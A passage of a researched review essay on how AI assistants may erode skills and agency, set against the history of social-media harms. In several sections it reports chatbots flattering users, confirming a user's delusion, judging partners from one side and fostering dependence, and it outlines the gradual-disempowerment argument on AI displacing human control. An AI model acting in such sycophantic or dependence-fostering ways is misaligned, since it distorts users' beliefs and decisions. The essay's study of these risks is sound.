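Neither better self-control nor a personal time limit helps people escape such a trap, but a rule that applied to everyone could. A student with no self-control problem may still use TikTok every day because being the only one to leave is worse than staying. Swarup lists six ways to reduce someone's agency, including changing the environment so that only bad options remain.

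The dollar figures are less certain than the general pattern. The students were putting a price on a four-week break, and a month without TikTok may appeal to people who wouldn't want to lose it for good. Their friends at other universities would also have stayed on the platforms, which may have made leaving together less attractive. And college students have unusually close-knit social lives, so being left out may matter less to a 50-year-old.

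### Dependence on AI assistants and companions

The evidence on compulsive use of AI is much weaker. The best experiment is probably a four-week randomised trial that Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues published in 2025. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, had 981 adults use ChatGPT every day and randomly varied whether people typed or spoke to it and what they talked about. People who used it more reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less contact with others. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how much people used it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Every group used the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one makes people dependent.

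Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. At least 3,850, or about one in 390, showed moderate or severe reliance, meaning at a minimum that the user had difficulty functioning without AI. In the worst cases, people asked Claude what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. At least 4,150 conversations showed moderate or severe emotional attachment. These users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and many as a romantic partner.

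In about a quarter of the reliance conversations, the user seemed to have no other working source of support. AI may have displaced friends and family, or people who already lacked them may have turned to AI. The figures count conversations, not people, so one very dependent person could account for dozens of them.

Lawsuits have brought the most serious cases to light. *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, a report by the European think tank CFG, describes the case of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after months of intensive contact with a Character.AI chatbot. Legal filings allege that he grew emotionally dependent on the chatbot and withdrew from other people. Such cases justify looking for safeguards, but they are allegations about individuals and can't show how often chatbots cause such harm.

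A better test would repeat the social media experiment with chatbots. If users would pay for a device that limited their own access, that would be good evidence of a self-control problem. Heavy use alone is weak evidence, since a programmer may happily consult an assistant a hundred times a day.

### Accepting wrong answers

Some people worry more about whether they still think for themselves while using AI than about how long they use it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people use a tool to help their own reasoning.

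Their three experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. In the first experiment, 121 people worked on seven such puzzles alone and 238 could consult an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation each time.

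People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident than people who worked alone (77% versus 65%), even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

The table shows how often people in the three experiments followed the assistant's answer once they had consulted it.

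| Conditions | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 93% | 80% | 13 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80% | 75% | 6 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67% | 72% | −5 |
| Experiment 3, no reward or feedback | 88% | 80% | 8 |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 92% | 58% | 34 |

Without a reward or feedback, people barely distinguished between right and wrong answers. When they earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and immediately learned whether they were right, they rejected wrong answers twice as often but still accepted more than half of them.

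However, Shaw and Nave count anyone who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, and many of these people would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. In the first experiment, access to a wrong assistant reduced accuracy by 14.3 points, and people consulted it on 52.8% of those puzzles. If it affected only the puzzles on which they consulted it, then:

right answers lost per 100 consultations = 14.3 ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27

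People followed wrong advice in about 80 of every 100 consultations, so in roughly two thirds of the cases that count as surrender, the assistant left them no worse off. Some may have reached the tempting answer themselves, asked the assistant to check it and got the same answer, which is bad luck more than a failure to think.

Relying on the assistant was also a good strategy on average. It raised accuracy by 25.2 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.3 when it was wrong, so access to it improved average accuracy as long as it was right more than 36% of the time (14.3 ÷ 39.5). Ordinary assistants do far better than that on such puzzles, and participants had no reason to expect sabotage. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. It would be more worrying if people kept deferring after they had good reason to stop.

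Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by having each participant discuss reasoning questions with an AI in five conversations. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, the AI was always right for some people, right half the time for others, and always wrong for the rest.

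When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong AI's success in changing their minds fell from 56% to 35% over the first four conversations, while the always-right AI's rose from 80% to 95%. Without feedback, participants didn't learn to tell the two apart, and the always-wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one.

Even with feedback, the always-wrong AI persuaded people 61% of the time in the fifth conversation. However, the researchers had chosen the question each person was least sure about, and about 40% would have switched answers by chance. Participants also knew that the AI had often been wrong, but they couldn't tell whether it had made mistakes or was deliberately misleading them.

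In everyday life, people often ask AI about things they can't easily check, such as whether to change careers, so they rarely get the quick corrections that helped in these experiments. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who get AI advice are less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they are rewarded for accuracy.

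Both teams deliberately made their AI unreliable, but an ordinary chatbot can also mislead people by agreeing with them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out the hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Suppose someone guesses that each number is two more than the last, and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 as another example. This fits the guess, but it also fits the rule "any even numbers", so the person becomes more confident without learning which rule is right. The ordinary chatbot hindered people about as much as one told to confirm their guesses, while people who saw random examples of the true rule found it about five times as often. Confidence rose only slightly with the ordinary chatbot, by 5.4 points (d = 0.24).

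### Handing over judgements in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for this kind of influence in the 1.5 million Claude conversations they studied. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

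| Type | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion of persecution | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | A user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 0.01–0.08% | None found |
| Distorted actions | A user lets the AI make decisions in many areas of life | 0.01–0.08% | 0.018% |

Severe cases were therefore rare, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 severe cases daily. Milder problems were much more common in some areas. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

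The AI agreed with what users already believed, called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story, or wrote complete messages for users to send. These behaviors were more common than invented falsehoods, which were rare. Some users sent the AI's messages and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

These rates are rough. Claude itself classified the conversations, and Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. That isn't very reassuring for rare events, because if the classifier wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. But the study probably also missed real cases, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always return to say so.

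Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three types of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only where users seemed to have acted against their values or accepted judgements that weren't their own, and these users had often expressed regret.

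A company that trained its AI only to please users could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that selecting the answers it scored highest had little effect on how often replies were disempowering. People may simply rate personal conversations more warmly, so the ratings don't prove that they like being disempowered. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that challenged them.

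The share of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Users may have come to trust AI more, or fewer may have left ratings to complain about basic errors as the AI made fewer of them.

### How to tell delegation from surrender

Handing over a decision can also give people more control. Swarup argues that tools extend agency because they let people do more and therefore pursue new goals. With an AI assistant, someone who speaks little German can dispute a German tax bill. In the social media experiment, people set time limits a day ahead and let an app enforce them the next evening, even if they then wanted more time, and their phone use came closer to what they wanted overall.

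Sharma and colleagues agree that deference isn't harmful in itself, since patients defer to doctors and children to parents. They also say that losing a skill is disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on it. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars isn't disempowering if you have GPS. CFG's *Why we turn to AI systems* proposes a similar standard, under which influence is compatible with self-determination if people can become aware of it, weigh it against their own goals and contest it, and if it doesn't exploit their weaknesses to bypass deliberation.

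The best way to tell whether people have delegated a task to an AI or surrendered control to it is to see what they do when it starts to get things wrong. People who have delegated a task still have their own aim, so they should notice when the results no longer serve it and take the task back, whereas those who have surrendered control will carry on. Researchers can test this by secretly making an assistant worse, letting people see the results and measuring whether they rely on it less. People can pass this test without checking every answer. Hardly anyone checks a calculator, for example, but most people would stop using one that had given them three wrong totals.

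By this test, participants in Jones and colleagues' study who got feedback were mostly delegating, because they followed the always-wrong AI less and less. Those who got no feedback can't be judged this way, since they had no clear evidence that anything was wrong. Shaw and Nave's participants did better with rewards and feedback but still followed most of the AI's wrong answers, which suggests a mixture of the two.

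Judgements about values need a different test because they have no agreed correct answers. Before people write a difficult message to an ex-partner, with or without AI, researchers could ask what they want it to achieve, then ask a month later whether it served that purpose. The group without AI is essential because people also regret messages they wrote themselves.

People must also be able to take the task back in practice. Someone who is free to work alone may seldom do it if they have lost the skill, or if they give up sooner without help, as people did in two of Liu's three experiments.

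### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI rebelling or seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly by deliberate action, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
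3. If AI does that work, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so trouble in one spreads. A company that gains economic power can use it to shape laws that bring it still more.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may even struggle to survive.

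The argument depends mostly on its second step. Kulveit and colleagues note that wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of American national income, and that consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. Companies serve people because people have money, which most of them get by working. Similarly, a state that depends on taxes from its workers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content. If it could depend on taxes from AI companies instead, it would have less reason to do so.

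Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work, whereas AI could eventually do nearly all mental work better than people. If AI gets that far, their argument answers the objection that people have feared machines for two centuries and have mostly become richer. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

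People might also notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies that profit from AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion, and that anyone who refused to use AI would lose out to those who did. Resistance could fail for these reasons, but it wouldn't have to. Governments banned child labour, for example, even though factory owners profited from it.

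People also don't always need to work to have influence. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments spend heavily on them. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that no country has run a democracy in which almost nobody's work is needed. Both points are fair, and past experience can't settle the matter.

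Evidence about individuals has limited bearing on this argument. A population with perfect self-control that checked every AI answer could still lose its influence if employers stopped needing people, while people who followed chatbots' advice all day could still hold power through their votes and their work.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest one connection. In their account, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone before AI competes with people on its own. If the people in those teams let the AI's values replace their own, and the teams win because they are faster, a growing share of important work will reflect values nobody chose. But their study found the least disempowerment in technical work such as software development, where such teams are most common.

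The experiments with students on TikTok and Instagram offer closer support. They show that people can each make a reasonable choice and together sustain something many of them would pay to end. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of companies and countries that adopt AI because their rivals do. The experiments make this somewhat more plausible, but the students' problem involved an app, and a ban could have solved it.

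More direct evidence would come from institutions. One sign would be a sustained fall in labour's share of national income. In the United States this share has drifted down since about 2000, long before generative AI, so a further fall alone wouldn't show that AI was the cause. Another sign would be institutions losing the ability to take work back from AI. A welfare office that delegates claim assessments to AI can take them back if it keeps staff who can overrule the AI and do the assessments themselves. If it has dismissed those staff and nobody left knows how to assess a claim, it can't take the work back, even if it has the legal right to.

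## How far does the comparison between social media and AI hold?

Social media is a good precedent for the commercial pressures on AI companies and for a slow public response, but a poor one for how people lose skills or fail to learn them. Autopilots and calculators are better precedents for that because, like AI, they do part of a person's work.

The history of social media is also less settled than many people who draw lessons from it assume. One side says that companies saw the harm and ignored it, while the other says that people became alarmed before the evidence justified it. Their dispute is mostly about depression and anxiety in teenagers, so resolving it would not settle how social media affects attention.

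### The case that companies ignored visible harm

Haidt and Rausch set out the case against the platforms in a chapter of *World Happiness Report 2026*, edited by Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026). They present seven lines of evidence, as a lawyer would in a civil trial:

1. what young people report about themselves
2. what parents, teachers and clinicians report
3. internal company documents
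4. studies that compare heavy and light users at one point in time
5. studies that follow the same people over time
6. randomised trials in which people cut their use
7. natural experiments, which compare places that got fast internet or a platform at different times

The trials provide the best causal evidence. A meta-analysis of 32 trials, with 5,544 participants, found that cutting social media use reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. The most informative natural experiment is based on Facebook's spread from one American college to the next between 2004 and 2006. Symptoms of mental illness rose soon after Facebook reached a campus. Other studies use the arrival of broadband, but broadband also brought games, films and other things, so it is harder to attribute their results to social media.

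The company documents support the charge that platforms ignored what they knew. In 2020 Meta asked randomly chosen users to leave Facebook for a week, and they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta dropped the project, and one employee reportedly compared burying the results to what tobacco companies did. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* reports that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for addicting and harming a young user.

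It is harder to show that the harm was visible early. Meta ran its experiment 16 years after Facebook's launch. The college study used surveys from the 2000s, but economists didn't publish it until 2022. Hardly anyone was measuring the harm at first, though it may have been measurable from the start.

Haidt and Rausch ask readers to apply the standard of a civil court, whether harm is more likely than not. They argue that restricting social media by mistake would do little harm, because children would only have to wait until 16 to open an account, whereas failing to act by mistake would expose millions of them to mental illness and abuse.

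### The case that alarm ran ahead of the evidence

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940, and parents complained that they couldn't keep the device out of their homes. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, uses such cases to argue that societies react to each new medium in the same four stages:

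1. The public starts to worry about a technology that takes up children's time.
2. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers.
3. Scientists have no shared theory to build on, so they start again with the basic questions they asked about the previous technology.
4. Their results come too late to guide policy, and everyone's attention moves to something newer.

In the 1950s, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. Legislators restricted comics, but youth aggression remained a problem. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests that some current worries about AI may also fade as people get used to it.

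But a worry can fade even if it was right. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people are less likely to believe a technology corrupts the young if they have personal experience of it. It also cites Socrates, who warned that writing would make learners forgetful. He may have been right, since few people today can recite a long poem from memory, but hardly anyone considers that a serious loss.

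In *The great rewiring*, a review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, the psychologist Candice Odgers (2024) applies the sceptical reading to social media. She writes that hundreds of researchers have looked for the large effects Haidt describes and found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". She says studies that followed people over time suggested that troubled teenagers turn to social media, not that social media makes them depressed. She also cites an analysis of 72 countries that found no consistent link between well-being and the spread of social media.

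The most authoritative statement on this side is *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. The committee concluded that the research doesn't establish that social media has changed the health of teenagers as a whole. It accepted that social media harms some teenagers, for example through lost sleep and unhealthy comparisons with others. But it also found benefits, such as support for teenagers who feel excluded offline, and it judged broad restrictions neither practical nor desirable.

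### How each side answers the other

Haidt and Rausch reply that the committee answered the historical question of whether social media caused the rise in teenage mental illness in the 2010s, which is different from whether it is safe for a teenager today. A product can be unsafe even if nobody can prove that it affected national statistics. The distinction is sound, and the committee's own list of harms is consistent with it. The psychologist Jean Twenge, who sides with Haidt, complained about the committee's treatment of the evidence she gave it, saying "they chose to ignore all of it" (Medical Xpress, 2023).

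The National Academies committee also explained why its conclusion doesn't mean social media is safe. If everyone in a population smoked, smoking couldn't explain much about why some people got lung cancer and others didn't. Similarly, if nearly every teenager uses social media, comparing teenagers with each other may reveal little about how it affects them all.

Haidt and Rausch also dispute the studies that Odgers cites on whether depression or social media use comes first. By their account, one measured email and direct messages instead of time on social media, another found no sign that distress led to more use, and a third found that it did, but only in girls. After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression* sets out the dispute in more detail. However, a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, which followed about 25,000 pupils in Greater Manchester, did not find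 that heavier use led to later symptoms.

The two sides report similarly small effects and disagree mainly about whether effects of that size matter. The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found that cutting social media use had an average benefit of d = 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Critics reanalysed the same data and found that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse (−0.18), while longer ones helped (0.16). That benefit is still small, as are the effects of 0.19 and 0.28 in the larger meta-analysis.

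Haidt and Rausch argue that effects of this size matter a great deal. On a common well-being scale with an average of 51 and an SD of 7, a score below 41 suggests depression. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 SD, the average effect in these trials, the share below 41 would fall from 7.7% to 5.0%, or by about a third. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that everyone gains equally and that a change measured over a week or two would last. Participants also knew that they had cut down on social media, and many had probably heard that this would be good for them, so their expectations may have raised their scores. Meta raised a version of this objection when it dismissed its own experiment as "tainted" by media coverage. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the objection is valid. The trials may also underestimate the effect, because they can't capture the benefit of a whole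 school giving up social media together.

The historical claim is the weakest part of Haidt and Rausch's case. Helliwell and colleagues, who edited the report, point out that young people's happiness has fallen in North America and Western Europe, but in the rest of the world, where social media is just as common, it hasn't fallen relative to adults' happiness. Haidt and Rausch cite other data showing that 15-year-olds' life satisfaction fell in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. The editors conclude that heavy social media use puts people at risk and is an important part of the explanation in some countries, but doesn't fully explain the decline.

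The blog Replication Index objects to Haidt and Rausch's courtroom format because a prosecutor presents only one side and because they ask readers to accept a lower standard of proof. Official reviews can be selective too. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescents and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

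The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Odgers thinks the platforms need considerable reform. Orben, who coined the phrase about the cycle of panics, told the University of Cambridge that science "simply cannot deal with the pace of digital technology development" and warned against repeating this failure with AI. Haidt attributes the late response to companies hiding what they knew, while Orben attributes it to research that was slow and kept starting from scratch. Both explanations are consistent with at least the weaker form of the timing claim, that nobody set up the right measurements in time.

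### The two technologies point by point

| Feature | Social media | AI assistants | How well the comparison holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on effort | Draws people away from a task | Do part or all of the task | Poorly |
| What people give up | Hours | Steps of their own work | Poorly |
| Source of income | Mostly advertising | Subscriptions, business customers and, increasingly, advertising | Partly |
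| Network effects | Strong, because friends are on the platform | Weak, because an assistant works without other users | Poorly |
| Personal tailoring | Chooses posts for each user | Write answers for each user | Well |
| Cost of abstaining | Mainly lost contact, and less if everyone stops | Mainly lost help, even if everyone stops | Poorly |
| Speed of adoption | Over eight years for Facebook to reach a billion users | Under four years for ChatGPT | Well, but AI is faster |
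| Testing people without it | Hard for mood, easier for attention | Easy for most skills | Poorly |

**Effort.** Social media and AI harm learning in different ways, although *We lost our kids to social media. Now AI wants their minds* (Dhawan, 2025) treats them as two stages of one process. It says that social media stole children's attention and that AI "risks stealing their cognition". A student who watches TikTok during homework does the work badly or late, while one who pastes the questions into a chatbot hands in good work but skips the practice. Even a student who concentrates well can miss out on practice this way.

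For the same reason, hours of use are a reasonable first measure of exposure to a feed but a poor measure of exposure to an assistant. Two students may each spend an hour with a chatbot, one arguing with it about a proof and the other copying its answers. Researchers need to know which steps of the work each student left to the chatbot. In the Chinese county, students who used AI for longer lost more, but those who kept spending as much time on homework lost little.

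Most of what a teenager loses by leaving Instagram depends on other people being there, which is why many students would pay for everyone to leave together. The help a consultant gets from ChatGPT with code doesn't depend on whether anyone else uses it, so if everybody gave up AI, they would all lose that help. Haidt and Rausch's argument for acting on weaker proof assumes that people lose little from restrictions, so it doesn't carry over easily to AI.

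Schoolwork may be an exception. If teachers grade homework against the work of the rest of the class, a student who refuses to use AI falls behind classmates who use it. Students may then all use it even though they would all learn more without it. Researchers could test this by asking students how much they would pay for everyone in their year, including themselves, to stop using AI. Bursztyn's team asked the same question about TikTok.

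**Tailoring.** A feed uses clicks and viewing time to predict which posts will hold a person's attention. An assistant responds to what the person has written, which often reveals more, and some assistants also draw on earlier conversations. The research on sycophantic chatbots suggests that this makes flattery and one-sided advice easier. Tailoring can also help, because a tutor can teach better when it can identify the step a student has misunderstood.

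**Speed and measurement.** Fast adoption leaves researchers little time to compare users with non-users before everyone becomes a user, which is the same problem as studying smoking in a population where everyone smokes. But researchers have started sooner with AI, and measurement is easier because they can take the assistant away and set an exam. The first large trials of giving up Facebook came more than ten years after its launch, while Bastani's team published its maths trial less than three years after ChatGPT's launch. The public is also more sceptical of AI than it was of social media at first, a suggestion the data scientist Nathan Sanders agreed with in Marketplace's *What do generative AI and social media have in common*.

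Early tests matter more for AI than for social media because users' complaints are a less reliable warning of harm. Haidt and Rausch defend their use of young people's testimony by comparing social media to a food allergy. They argue that people can notice feeling worse soon after using social media and can check this repeatedly, whereas they couldn't trace a cancer to something that happened years before. By this reasoning, lost learning is more like the cancer, since the Turkish students who learned less with a chatbot didn't notice.

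### Advertising, subscriptions and what they reward

Social media companies' advertising revenue tends to rise with the time users spend on the platform, according to the National Academies. Until recently, AI companies relied mainly on subscriptions. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort" and combining it with AI "uniquely unsettling", according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI to Show Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

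That changed on 9 February 2026, when OpenAI began showing ads to American adults who use ChatGPT's free version or Go, its cheapest subscription. OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that answers will stay independent of advertising. More expensive subscriptions have no ads. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI also said it would keep ads away from users it believes to be under 18 and from topics such as health and politics. By the end of August, ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers, and OpenAI was extending sales to Europe, India, the Middle East and North Africa, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

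OpenAI turned to advertising because few users pay for ChatGPT. For October 2025, *ChatGPT Shows Ads* lists 800 million weekly users and a reported 35 million Plus and Pro subscribers, or about 4%. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* cites an earlier estimate of about 5%. Advertising income is still small, at roughly $1 a year for each weekly user. Meta earned about $160 billion from advertising in 2024, or nearly $50 for each daily user of its apps. If OpenAI tries to close that gap, it will have a strong reason to keep people chatting.

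A flat subscription gives an AI company less reason to encourage heavy use. Every answer uses computing power, so the heaviest users cost the most to serve but pay no more than anyone else. In this respect, subscriptions are better for users than advertising.

But they offer little protection against never-skilling or deskilling. People mostly pay for an assistant because it finishes their work, and a company that does more of the work for them can charge more. OpenAI also bills software developers by how much they use its models. A company could therefore profit from people doing less for themselves without showing ads or prolonging conversations. Some customers want to learn, but the people in Microsoft's experiment rated their AI less helpful when it made them think first.

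### Would AI repeat social media's mistakes?

The best-known argument that the comparison holds is *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made with Social Media*, which the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders published on the blog Schneier on Security in 2024. They argue that AI shares five features through which social media harmed society: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolisation. Their argument covers AI in general, including fake accounts and political propaganda. Some parts of it hold up better than others when applied only to assistants.

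Their prediction about advertising came true within two years. They particularly feared that users wouldn't be able to tell whether a chatbot recommended a toaster because it was good or because the manufacturer had paid. OpenAI says it keeps ads and answers apart. Outsiders could check this by asking the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads and comparing the recommendations.

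**Surveillance** applies at least as much to AI assistants as to social media. Schneier and Sanders argue that a useful personal assistant has to know a lot about its user, who may come to trust it like a friend. An advertiser could exploit that knowledge, so surveillance is more relevant to agency than to skill.

**Virality** hardly applies to chatbots. A false post can reach millions of people because users pass it on, while a chatbot's answer normally goes to one person. Schneier and Sanders's main example, a network of more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT, is a case of AI making social media worse.

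**Lock-in** has a different cause. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, but they stay with an AI assistant because of what it has learned about them. *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) proposes letting users take this personal information to a competing service, which would largely solve the problem. Moving their data wouldn't help people who can no longer write a report unaided, who could easily switch from ChatGPT to Claude but would still depend on AI.

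**Monopolisation** is a less certain parallel. Schneier and Sanders say that network effects let a few platforms dominate, but an AI assistant doesn't become much more useful to one person when a friend starts using it. The cost of training and running AI could still leave the market to a few very large companies. But competition wouldn't necessarily protect people's skills, since companies would compete to do more of their work for them.

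The comparison with AI assistants therefore holds well for advertising and surveillance, in a changed form for lock-in, and less clearly for the other two. All five concern companies' incentives or power. Even if the argument is right about business, it provides no evidence about skill, such as why a student who copies an answer fails the exam.

### Are autopilots and calculators better precedents?

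For trained workers, automation is a closer precedent for AI than social media is. A pilot with an autopilot and a programmer with an AI assistant both leave routine work to a machine, and both must step in when it fails. Automation researchers have also made specific predictions. Bainbridge, for example, predicted what would happen when people who learned the job by hand retire, and nothing in the history of social media would suggest that prediction.

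Aviation has safeguards against skill loss that most uses of AI lack. Pilots learn to fly by hand before they rely on the autopilot, and airlines test them regularly in simulators. Few employers test whether an analyst can still write a report without AI. An AI assistant also does many more kinds of work than an autopilot, such as drafting a contract, solving an equation and advising on a divorce.

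Calculators are the obvious precedent for schools, and they show that a tool can take over a task without ruining the skill, provided that pupils keep practising by hand. They are weaker evidence about what happens when practice stops. A chatbot can also read the problem and decide what to multiply, which pupils with calculators still have to do themselves.

The exam results suggest that the calculator comparison holds only for tools that leave students something to work out. If chatbots were like calculators in ordinary lessons, students who practised with them should have done about as well as others once the chatbot was taken away. In Turkey, this was true of students who had used a tutor that gave hints, but not of those who had used a chatbot that gave answers.

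Autopilots and calculators are of little use as precedents for who decides how people use AI. Airlines choose autopilots and teachers choose when to allow calculators, and both have reasons to care whether pilots and students keep their skills. Nobody has that role when a 14-year-old does homework at home with a free chatbot. Social media is the better precedent here, because a company chooses the design, earns money from use and holds most of the data, while parents and schools find out later what is happening. It is also the closer match for companion chatbots, which people use more for company than for work, and which raise concerns about time spent, attachment and influence.

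## How can slow harms be measured and acted on in time?

Researchers can measure a slow loss of skill by randomly giving people AI or withholding it, waiting some months, and testing everyone without it. Detecting a small effect this way takes about 800 people, and detecting an effect half that size takes about 3,100. Hardly anyone has run such a trial. Most new laws and court cases on social media and chatbots concern mental health, addiction and safety, and almost none cover attention or skill.

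### What went wrong in research on social media

*From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 prominent reviews on technology and young people's mental health to find out why extensive research had resolved so few questions. Eleven of the 12 systematic reviews rated the quality of the studies they covered, but only four took those ratings into account in their main findings. In two meta-analyses, the higher-quality studies found smaller or more consistent effects.

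**Self-reported screen time.** Most studies asked young people how many hours they spent on social media. People estimate this badly, and the total doesn't separate an hour of messaging friends from an hour of watching videos about self-harm. Mansfield and colleagues think the equivalent question in AI research, how often someone uses AI, may be an even worse measure. Many people won't notice the AI built into a search engine or a word processor, and the amount of use doesn't show whether a student asked for hints or for answers.

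Chat logs would show this, and they are easier to obtain than social media data. *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation* (Masiello, 2025) points out that many chatbots let users export their conversations, which they can then donate to researchers. A chat log also raises fewer privacy problems than a feed full of friends' posts. Masiello, whose firm advises AI companies, argues that a log affects only the user's privacy, but people who ask a chatbot about their relationship also reveal a lot about their partner.

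A one-off survey can't show whether teenagers' unhappiness or their social media use came first. Surveys that link AI use to weak critical thinking have the same flaw.

"Does social media harm mental health?" is a vague question because it doesn't specify which use, which outcome or what teenagers would otherwise be doing. Mansfield and colleagues criticise researchers who plot teenage depression over time and look for a device that arrived when it rose. Someone could make the same mistake with AI by plotting test scores against the release of ChatGPT. A better question would be how a year of access to full AI solutions for maths homework affects 14-year-olds' scores in an exam without AI, compared with the scores of classmates who did the same homework alone.

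**Samples are narrow.** Research on social media has mostly covered rich countries and has often left out minorities in those countries. Much of the evidence on AI comes from consultants, programmers and people paid to take online surveys. Mansfield and colleagues cite a study by the British regulator Ofcom in which two in five children aged 7 to 12 used generative AI, but the youngest participants in the best-known studies of AI and learning are secondary-school students.

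### Why the evidence comes late

Better methods are of little use if researchers can't get the data or can't afford the study. Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, argue that research on technology is stuck in a cycle, which the University of Cambridge describes roughly as follows:

1. Companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to universities and charities.
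2. These researchers lack money and company data, so they can't produce strong causal evidence in time.
3. Without that evidence, governments struggle to regulate.
4. Companies that face no regulation have little reason to pay for safety research.

Matias adds that some executives have allegedly refused to fund safety research until they see causal evidence, which they also decline to fund.

The inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl, shows how long it can take to get company data. She died by suicide in 2017, and the inquest found that harmful online content had contributed to her death. Her father had her phone, but technology companies took years to give the coroner data about her final months, according to Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*.

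Orben and Matias propose public registries where people can report harms, as drivers already report vehicle faults. Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, describes how a registry could be used to build a "Bad if true" list. A possible harm would go on the list after a severe report, before anyone had confirmed it, and would move up, down or off as evidence came in. Scientists could use the list to decide what to study, and companies could start working on a fix.

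A registry can only record harms that people notice. It might work well for a chatbot that encourages self-harm or a user who can't stop talking to an AI companion. It would probably miss lost learning, since the Turkish students who learned less with a chatbot didn't realise it. Routine tests that people take without AI, such as supervised exams, are a better early warning for loss of skill.

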